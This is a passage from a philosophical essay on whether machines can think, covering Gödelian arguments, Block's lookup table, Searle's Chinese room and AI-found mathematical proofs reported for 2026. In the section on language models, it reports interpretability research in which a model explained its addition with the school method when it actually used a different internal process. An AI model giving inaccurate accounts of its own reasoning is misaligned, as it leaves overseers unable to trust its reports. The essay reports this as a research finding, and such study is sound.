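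We often know that a simple system is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, using a principle from outside them. But a machine equipped with Gentzen's principle could give the same proof. Lucas's argument requires that we be able to recognize the consistency of *any* consistent machine, including one complicated enough to do everything a human mathematician does.

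The history of logic gives little reason for such confidence. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a theory of sets that turned out to be inconsistent. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorem would not apply to a system that Church had devised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosser and Stephen Kleene later proved that system inconsistent, so the theorem, which covers only consistent systems, did not apply to it.

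Lucas knew about this problem and discussed it at length in 1961. His main reply is that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies. When we notice we have contradicted ourselves, we withdraw one of the two statements, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove anything. He adds that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all.

These are good reasons to believe that we are not wildly inconsistent, but they don't show that we are consistent. A driver who always brakes for pedestrians he sees can still hit one he doesn't see. And even if we have to assume that we are consistent in order to think, the assumption could be false.

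Lucas tried a different approach in a 1996 talk, published as *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas 2003). He argued that the mechanist has to say whether the proposed machine is consistent. If the mechanist won't say that it is, the machine isn't a plausible model of a mind. If he will, we can rely on his word and conclude that G is true, although the machine can't prove it.

Lucas has an unfair advantage in this contest. He learns that G is true only because someone has told him that the machine is consistent. Given the same information, the machine could prove G too. Lucas would say that adding this information makes it a different machine, but he has also gained a premise that he didn't have before.

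The mechanist can also decline to name a machine. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that he might well be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help him decipher even a very complicated program. They might help him construct its Gödel sentence, but they would still have to establish that the program was consistent.

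The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts a sentence that C. H. Whiteley proposed in 1962, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". It seems to limit Lucas as G limits a machine. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and if he doesn't assert it, everyone else can see that it is true, yet nobody concludes from this that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

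Most logicians who have studied the argument think it fails. Even if it succeeded, it would not show that people could never build a mind. Lucas allows that a sufficiently complex device might answer its own Gödel question correctly. He says it would then no longer be "a machine within the meaning of the act", and its builders would have created a mind, much as parents do. No device could therefore refute his thesis, but only because he would not call a successful one a machine.

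Lucas does not say what the extra ingredient in a mind is. In his 1996 talk he says that he has difficulty with Descartes's doctrine of two substances, and calls himself "one-and-a-halfist at most". His dualism is about explanation. We explain the weather by regularities and a person's actions by reasons, and he thinks that neither kind of explanation can replace the other, which a physicalist could also accept.

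### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas about what his theorem shows, although he was more of a dualist. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, or both. The problems he had in mind are fairly simple to state, and amount to asking whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

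Suppose that human mathematics is consistent and that some machine can prove exactly what people can prove in principle. Then the machine is consistent, and Gödel showed how to express that fact as a statement about whole numbers. By his second incompleteness theorem, the machine can't prove this statement, so people can't either.

Gödel himself believed that the mind surpasses machines. He thought that human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could never answer, but he knew that this was not a mathematical argument. Feferman reports that, in a footnote to the lecture, Gödel allowed that physiologists might one day establish that the brain explains all mental phenomena and works like a Turing machine. Gödel spoke of the "impossibility of physico-chemical explanations" of human reason, but he did not claim that his theorem proved it.

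Even the cautious conclusion depends on an idealization, because Gödel was talking about what the mind could prove given unlimited time. Real mathematicians die, and produce only a finite number of theorems, which a machine could store. Feferman asks whether the idealized mind is that of a single immortal mathematician or of the whole profession, and calls it "hubris" to try to settle by mathematics alone what mathematicians can do.

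### Penrose's physical ingredient

Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second contains a new version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F together with the assumption that I am F.
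3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, although on our supposition it captures everything I can work out.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Unlike Lucas's argument, this one doesn't rely on the mechanist's word, but it relies even more heavily on self-knowledge. Chalmers thinks step 2 is the weakest point, and argues that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the contradiction in step 5 gives us no reason to reject step 1.

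The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that mathematicians aren't sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose replies that such mistakes can be corrected, and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. But many readers in the 1880s presumably regarded Kempe's theorem that way. If "unassailable" covers only beliefs that will never turn out to be wrong, mathematicians can't tell which of their beliefs are unassailable just by examining them.

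Unlike Gödel, Penrose is a materialist. He thinks that quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, put human thought beyond any program, and that these processes follow laws physicists have yet to discover. This at least gives scientists something to look for. Critics reply that the brain is too warm for delicate quantum effects to influence its cells, and Penrose accepts that neurons fire in a non-quantum way. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computation should.

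Turing foresaw this line of argument. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Turing says that if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing warns that this assumes the brain's behaviour can in principle be calculated, and mentions the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible. Penrose's view would therefore block the argument that engineers could produce human-level AI by simulating a brain, but only for simulations on an ordinary computer.

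Aaronson distinguishes between simulating a *particular* brain and simulating something brain-like that can pass the Turing test. Even if nobody could calculate what Turing would have said next, a computer might still say the kind of thing a person would say.

### Bringsjord against the singularity

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that a singularity is impossible. He distinguishes systems that can compute only what a Turing machine can from more powerful "super-Turing" systems. His main argument is that the first kind can never create the second, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. He also argues that humans are super-Turing and AI is not, so AI will never even reach the human level.

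Chalmers gives four replies, two to each argument. Against the main argument, he says that intelligence is not the same as computational power in this technical sense. Bringsjord has not ruled out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the ordinary class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it. So a machine could be far more intelligent than any human without being super-Turing.

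He also denies that an ordinary machine could never build a super-Turing one. Computation theory rules this out only if the machine has nothing to work with except its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can calculate, a machine could observe them and give instructions for assembling a device that exploits them. (An engineer doesn't need to be able to fly in order to build an aeroplane.)

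In reply to the second argument, Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are super-Turing. Bringsjord has elsewhere used Gödel's theorem to argue that they are, but Chalmers thinks these arguments fail. And if humans do have such powers and are part of nature, then physical processes produce those powers, and there is no obvious reason why we couldn't use the same processes in an artificial system.

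The point about Einstein matters most for a singularity, because designing a better processor does not seem to require a machine to prove its own Gödel sentence. The last reply is less general because it assumes that humans are wholly part of nature. People who think our mathematical powers come from a soul would reject that assumption, but Gödel's theorem does not support their view.

### The proofs of 2026

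In his 1996 talk, Lucas said that the Gödelian argument makes room for creativity, because it refutes the view that we are "necessarily unoriginal automata". He didn't consider whether automata have to be unoriginal. By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that he released 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and 17 million lines is probably more Lean than humans have ever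 written.

Volunteers began checking the proof immediately. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result. The communities also confirmed that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library, not an easier statement that resembles it.

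Alpöge and Claude discovered the proof together. In August, Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but produced a new partial result, and according to Anthropic it recommended that a human number theorist check what it had found. For the full proof, Alpöge chose the general approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a much simpler setting, and he identified the part of the real problem where they might work again. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

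Humans had less to do with finding the answer to the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space likewise keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found the argument. The company's researchers then confirmed it, and proof-checking programs accepted a formal version.

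The third result concerns VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem whose relation had been an open question since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers are sums of the same products, except that some products are subtracted in the determinant. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that there is no comparably quick way to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications grows too fast as the grid gets larger. Scott Aaronson reported that month in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI systems wrote both proofs. Both come with versions that Lean can check.

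### What the proofs refute

These results refute the claim that mathematical discovery requires a non-mechanical mind. Claude runs on ordinary digital computers. It makes some choices at random, but Lucas explicitly allowed machines to do that. If finding a deep new proof took a soul, or physics that no computer can simulate, Claude could not have found one.

Alpöge contributed something important to the Riemann proof, and a defender of the claim might say it was the non-mechanical part. But this doesn't explain the steps that surprised him, and it doesn't apply to the invariant subspace problem, where the model found the argument. The defender could also say, as with conversation, that Claude learned its mathematics from people. Alpöge did too, but neither of them could have learned these proofs that way, because nobody had written them down.

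The proofs also bear on the singularity, which would require machines to discover things that people haven't. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", and fears that this includes making AI better at making AI. Researchers can test much of their work on AI by measuring whether a new model outperforms an old one. But such a test can mislead, and may take weeks and a great deal of hardware, whereas a proof checker reliably rejects a bad step. Success in mathematics therefore makes an intelligence explosion more plausible but doesn't show that one will happen. It does show that machines can do original work without a non-physical mind.

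Lucas's own claim survives because it concerns Gödel sentences, not discovery. He said in 1961 that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect and still be unable to prove their own Gödel sentences. The Riemann hypothesis is not a Gödel sentence for Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it lies entirely within one formal system. No number of such proofs could show that a machine can prove its own Gödel sentence, but Lucas could not show that he can prove his own either.

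In principle, a much simpler machine could have found the same proof by writing out every possible string of symbols in order of length, checking whether each one proves the Riemann hypothesis, and stopping when it reached one that did. The search would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, but the machine would not need to have any ideas. Gödel's theorem doesn't distinguish this machine from Claude or from Alpöge, because it concerns which proofs exist and not how anyone finds them. Most people would say that finding a proof by having ideas is importantly different from finding the same proof by trying everything.

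## Block's lookup table: the right answers from the wrong process

In a 1981 paper, Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up its next line. Like an exhaustive search for a proof, it would get its results without having any ideas. Block argued that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster" even though it would pass a Turing test of that length whatever the judge typed.

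### How the machine works

Block begins with all the strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number of strings is finite because people can press only so many keys in that time. A very large team of programmers goes through the list and keeps the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. Block suggests that the programmers could keep the replies consistent by answering as one particular person would, such as his Aunt Bertha.

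After that, the machine needs only a simple program. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Block also describes a smaller version, shaped like a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on down every branch. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the table must also record when each character should appear, which Block left out. Aunt Bertha would need a while to divide 40,803 by 203, so without those timings the judge could recognize the machine by its speed.

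John McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon raised the idea in 1956, before Block's paper. McDermott quotes their view that a definition of "thinking" has to involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". A year earlier, in the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues had described intelligence purely in terms of behaviour, so either he had changed his mind or he thought "thinking" and "intelligent" should be defined differently.

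Block thinks a table could control a robot too. Suppose Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution, there is a finite number of possible pictures, and so a finite number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and write down what the robot should do after each. The robot would then pass Descartes's action test as well as his conversation test.

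### Why Block denies that it is intelligent

Block argues against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that intelligence is just the ability to behave in certain ways. The version he attacks defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His machine has that capacity. If it isn't intelligent, the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

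Block's first reason for calling the machine unintelligent is that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. Someone could object that every program owes its abilities to programmers. Block replies that if we ever build an intelligent machine, we will probably give it general ways of learning and solving problems. What it then does with them will be its own achievement, just as a grown woman's jokes are her own and not her parents'.

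Block compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we learn this, we stop thinking he is good at chess, although his moves are as strong as before.

Block says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow intelligence from. The fault is that its processing is too elementary. It lacks a kind of "richness", which may have to do with applying abstract principles, and Block admits that he can't say much more than that. He can still refute a definition of intelligence, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one. But his argument gives us little help with a machine whose processing is richer than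 a lookup table's but less rich than a person's.

McDermott thinks nearly everyone accepts the comparison with a toaster too quickly. Suppose a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind in full, and we agreed that it was intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by "unrolling" its loops, which means writing a step out three times instead of telling the program to repeat it three times. If the test can last only an hour, an optimizer could in principle unroll the whole Bertha program into an immense list of the form "if the judge has typed this, answer that", which is Block's table. No step of the unrolling changes what the program does, and McDermott asks at which step it stops being intelligent.

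The lack of a sharp line doesn't show much, since nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald. The last steps are also a problem, because the optimizer has to fill in Bertha's reply to every possible remark, and it is hard to see how it could do so without working out what the Bertha program would say. So if that program thinks, the thinking happens while the optimizer runs, and the finished table only replays the results. This counts against McDermott's claim that the optimizing is mindless, since the optimizer would have to do all of the program's work.

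Other critics deny that the machine behaves like a person. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami 2005) argues that what matters is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. After an hour the machine has nothing left to say, while Aunt Bertha could go on, so their behaviour differs even if no test ever lasts that long.

Block answers that people run out of replies too, because they die, and that programmers could in principle make a table that lasts a lifetime. This seems too quick, since a person who dies in the middle of an argument has not run out of replies. One could say that Aunt Bertha has an ability to converse that would let her continue forever if she had unlimited time and memory. Block accepts this, but points out that it describes the mechanisms behind her behaviour, which he wanted his opponents to consider.

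### How large the table would be

A fast typist types about 500 characters a minute, or 30,000 in an hour. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. That is roughly 10⁴²⁹⁰⁰, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe.

Nearly all those strings are gibberish, and the table can leave them out. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information, the figure used in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014). There are effectively two ways to continue at each point instead of 27, which leaves 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰.

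The tree version is much smaller still, because it needs to branch only where the judge is typing. If the judge types half the characters, the tree has about 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ branches, or 10⁴⁵⁰⁰, which is still far too many to build in practice.

Other estimates vary with their assumptions. Block considers a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for a conversation of about a hundred sentences. McDermott gets about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ for fifty exchanges in which the judge may type up to 500 characters at a time. By his figures, the messages a judge could type in a single turn outnumber the smallest physically meaningful volumes in the observable universe.

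Block accepts that his machine may be physically impossible and says it doesn't matter. He is attacking a definition, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute one. (He does suggest that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit inside a head, and imagines creatures the size of electrons doing the recording.)

This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behavior. But most people who are impressed by a machine's conversation treat it as evidence of intelligence. A footprint on a beach is excellent evidence that someone has walked there, even though the wind could conceivably have made it. Similarly, if a lookup table that could hold a conversation would not fit in the universe, we needn't worry that the machine we are talking to is one.

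### What a passed test is evidence of

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber agrees that memorization is the best objection to behavioural tests. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he explains that a machine repeating memorized answers shows no intelligence, yet a judge might be unable to tell. He responds by calculating how long such a machine could keep going.

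Shieber generously assumes that the table fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10⁻³⁵ metres long. For a spoken test, he assumes 200 words a minute and five bits a word, so the table can cover only about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would add little more than half a second, because each extra bit of conversation doubles the storage needed.

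Even 37 seconds is too high a limit, because a signal from the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber allows for the time it takes to fetch an answer, the limit falls to 27 seconds. For a memory with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

An earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), compares the test to interactive proofs in computer science. In an interactive proof, a questioner becomes convinced of something by asking questions that the other party can't predict. Someone without the right ability has only a tiny chance of answering them all by luck. A judge similarly samples a few of the countless possible conversations, and a machine prepared for only a small fraction of them would almost certainly fail. Passing would therefore be very strong evidence,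 though not logical proof, that the machine has a general ability to converse.

Real judges are not as unpredictable as this requires. Most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments made small talk. A machine with a good stock of answers about the weather and weekend plans would do better against them than against someone choosing topics at random. Block similarly suggests combining a relatively small table with tricks like ELIZA's. So far such tricks haven't been enough, as ELIZA's results showed.

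The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed building the size limit into the definition of intelligence. As Block reports it, Dennett defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly *without* an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the memory or searching required. One of Block's two replies is that a condition on how much memory a system uses is a condition on its inner workings, so Dennett has conceded the main point. This seems right, and it means they disagree much less than they appear to.

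Block's other reply is that the condition is not strict enough. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could run for years on the same equipment, so there is no explosion. Block thinks it is still "arguably" unintelligent, because it is calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy, but he says he doesn't have room for a full argument. He needs one, because the machine's processing is clearly not elementary, so if it doesn't think, the reason must be quite different.

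The table also bears on the view of Lucas and Penrose that human minds can do what no computer can. The table is finite, and a computer with enough memory could use it, so no conversation of limited length is beyond computers in principle. In 2011, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson concluded that anyone who thinks computers can't imitate us should argue about efficiency instead. They would have to show that any program able to pass for human would be too big or too slow to be practical. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim. There is now strong evidence against it, because language models running on hardware that fits in a building pass for human for a quarter of an hour.

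### Levesque's adding game

It is hard to say what a program for conversation must be like, so the computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, uses a task that everyone understands. A man who can't add sits in a room with a book. People pass him a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the sum.

The first book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The man turns to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on, until he reaches a single number and copies it out. He gets every sum right, but he plainly isn't adding. The book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, which would not fit in the universe even if every atom could hold as many entries as the universe has atoms.

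The second book is only as long as a pamphlet. It contains a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, and instructions for working through the list one column at a time from the right, writing down a digit and carrying the rest. Levesque says that someone who memorizes this book has learned to add, which seems right, since most of us learned the same way. The man may not know that this is called addition, or even that the marks stand for numbers.

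Levesque then considers a book between these two, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device needs 10²⁰ entries, which was about the limit of what anyone could build when he wrote. The man uses it to add the first number to the second, then the result to the third, and follows further instructions for the digits that carry over. Levesque counts this as adding too, in a system where each ten-digit number is treated as a single digit. So a method can rely on lookup and still count as addition, since every method of addition involves looking something up. But a method that can handle long lists also has to break the problem into parts and combine the partial answers.

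He concludes that nobody could physically produce the sums without adding, and that it is absurd to expect conversation, which is far more complicated, to be easier to fake. The first part is convincing. The second depends on what counts as faking. A pocket calculator adds, in Levesque's sense, and few people think it understands numbers. His game shows that a machine which converses must be working its answers out, but a person might accept that and still deny that the machine understands a word. (Searle, whom Levesque was answering, makes that different complaint.)

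### How much language models look up

A language model stores its knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If each conversation took up only one bit, and there were only two ways to continue after each character, a lookup table of that size would be full after about 44 characters, the length of "Hello, how are you? I'm fine, how about you?" So no language model that can talk for fifteen minutes is a lookup table like Block's.

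Models do memorize a lot, and some can recite long passages of well-known books. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured how much they can hold by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorized until they reached this capacity, then relied more on general patterns. Too little room for a lookup table seems to be part of why models learn these patterns.

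A model's size doesn't show what it does instead of looking up answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced several processes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, including how it adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", components that are each active for a recognizable kind of input, and followed which features influenced which.

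The model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. The other dealt only with the last digits, and included a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The last-digit step is a lookup, much like the table of single digits in Levesque's pamphlet, but the model had to combine its result with the estimate.

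The same feature was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In one case the model was predicting the year a journal volume came out, which depends on the volume number and the year the journal began. A list of memorized sums would not help there unless some earlier step had identified the problem as addition.

When someone asked the model how it had got its answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, but the researchers had seen it use a different process. Block's general warning therefore applies to real machines, since a system's output can be a poor guide to how it works, even when that output is an explanation of its own process.

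Doing one small sum is much simpler than holding an hour's conversation, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody yet knows how much of a model's small talk comes from stock phrases and how much the model composes. The new proofs of 2026 are a clearer case of composing.

### The missing ingredient is physical

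Someone who believes in a mental substance might cite Block's machine as support. They could argue that the machine behaves perfectly but has no mind, so a mind must be something more than behaviour, and the soul is the traditional candidate.

Block argues that behaving like a human isn't enough to make a machine intelligent, but it doesn't follow that intelligence requires a non-physical mind. His machine is physically very different from a human brain. Anyone who opened it would find an enormous store of sentences and a simple device for searching them, and could see what was wrong without considering whether it had a soul. The machine lacks a kind of information processing that Block expects engineers could build into a different one. To support the claim that minds are non-physical, a philosopher would need two systems with the same inner workings, only one of which had a mind.

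The lookup table also shows that the claim about behaviour means little if "needs" refers to logical necessity. A table with no inner mind could in principle produce any hour of human behaviour. It couldn't do so in the actual universe, so a machine that talks like us for an hour must be doing something internally other than looking up answers. We may call that an inner mind, but so far we only have reason to believe that the machine computes.

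An intelligence explosion needs at least as much. Block's programmers could include conversations in which Aunt Bertha explains how to build a better processor, but one of them would have to invent the processor first. A machine that only looked up its answers would never surpass the people who wrote them, except by the sort of cosmic accident that Block allows.

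## Searle's Chinese room and his case against superintelligence

Block thought a lookup table was the wrong kind of program, but that a better one might still make a machine intelligent. A year earlier, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle had argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could be enough. He imagined following a program by hand, and pointed out that he could give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word of it. In 2014 he argued on similar grounds that nobody needs to fear a superintelligent machine.

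Searle's original target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader can tell without being told that he didn't eat it. The program could too, because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

Some AI researchers claimed that a computer running such a program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand stories. Searle called this view *strong AI*. He had no objection to *weak AI*, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

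### The man in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. Then they pass in a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

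Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. In a version he published in Scientific American in 1990, someone asks in Chinese what his favourite colour is, and he replies without knowing that the question was about colours. In the original version he also gets stories in English and answers questions about them in English. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones.

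Searle concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because he has everything the program could give the computer. He means the argument to cover every program, including one that works out its answers instead of looking them up, since a person could in principle follow any program by hand.

Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, sets out the argument in premises, roughly like this:

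1. Programs are formal: they specify operations on symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have content: a thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Form is not sufficient for content.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Philosophers call the "aboutness" in step 2 *intentionality*. The Chinese room is meant to support step 3. Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, adds that the man in the room might hand back a suitable reply to a joke in Chinese without understanding the joke.

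Searle concludes only that a program by itself can't give a machine a mind, so a machine might still have one for some other reason. His argument is about whether we should say that the machine understands, and it doesn't rule out any behaviour. Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so in his example the behaviour doesn't require an understanding of Chinese.

Someone might object that step 1 describes a program on paper, whereas a running program is a physical process, which could produce understanding even if the written program can't. Searle would answer that the same program could run on a computer, on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. He thinks the program can't be what produces understanding, just as a knitting pattern can't be what makes a jumper warm, since a jumper knitted from wire to the same pattern isn't warm.

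This assumes that understanding is like warmth, which depends on the material. Searle also compares it to weather, and says nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. The discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, on the web forum LessWrong, includes a good counterexample: a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. Step 3 is true if understanding is like rain, but false if it is like arithmetic, where the right operations are enough whatever carries them out.

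### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Searle presented the example to several AI researchers before he published it, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it. According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics say that a Chinese-speaking subsystem inside him would understand it. Searle replies that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part would know only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers,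 and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands Chinese, but his answer doesn't prove that it fails to understand. Suppose the rules produce the answer "blue" to the question about colours, while Searle's own favourite is red. If anybody in the story prefers blue, it isn't Searle, even after he has memorized the rules. So we should expect him not to know what the Chinese answers mean whether or not the system as a whole understands them, which makes his ignorance poor evidence either way.

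Searle also finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man alone does not. But the work involved would be far greater than the story suggests. A language model that used a trillion parameters for each word would need about a trillion multiplications per word. A man who did one every second would take more than 30,000 years to produce one word. Our sense of what is absurd comes from ordinary rooms and books, and I doubt anyone's intuition is reliable about a process like that.

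The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can look at hamburgers and pick them up. Searle responds by putting himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He adds that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough, because the reply adds causal connections with the world.

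That is a real concession, but it counts only against strong AI as Searle defined it. Engineers can build robots, so it gives no reason to think that machines can't understand. The reply is also somewhat plausible. A person's word "hamburger" means hamburger partly because she can recognize one and order one, and a robot could learn to do both. Searle answers that the man inside doesn't know what the symbols stand for, but the man is again only one part of the machine, so this answer is no better than the one about the memorized rule book.

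According to the *brain simulator reply*, a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain must understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle replaces the computer with a network of water pipes. A man opens and closes valves according to a rule book, and each connection in the network corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in the speaker's brain. The network produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. According to Searle, the simulation reproduces the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

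No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, so the fact that no single pipe does proves little. Searle could fairly reply that each of us knows from experience that a brain can produce understanding, and nobody knows this about a system of pipes. That is a reason to doubt that the pipes understand, but Searle wants to show that copying the pattern of neuron firing could *never* be enough. To show that, he would need to know which properties of the brain matter for understanding.

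Searle admits that if a robot had a simulated brain and behaved just like a person, we would find it "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would stop doing so once we learned that it was following a formal program. When critics point out that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, he answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. This is a fair reply to Turing's polite convention, but it gives us no way to tell whether a machine that behaves like a person understands anything.

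### Brains, programs and dualism

Searle denied that computers understand, but he did not believe in souls. He held that brains cause minds by ordinary biological processes, much as mammary glands produce milk. He said that machines can think, because "we are precisely such machines". A man-made machine could think too, if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain. He considered whether it could do so with a different chemistry a matter for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

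Searle repeated the point in a letter to The New York Review of Books after a 1990 review discussed his views. He claimed that brains cause consciousness, so any other system that causes it must have the relevant powers too. He denied holding that being made of transistors prevents a computer from being conscious. He called his general position *biological naturalism*.

Searle accuses his opponents of being the real dualists. According to strong AI, only the program matters, and the same program could run on any hardware, or even on a "Cartesian mental substance". So anyone who hopes to create a mind just by writing a program must believe that the mind is separable from the brain. He admits that this isn't Descartes's dualism, because it doesn't involve two kinds of substance.

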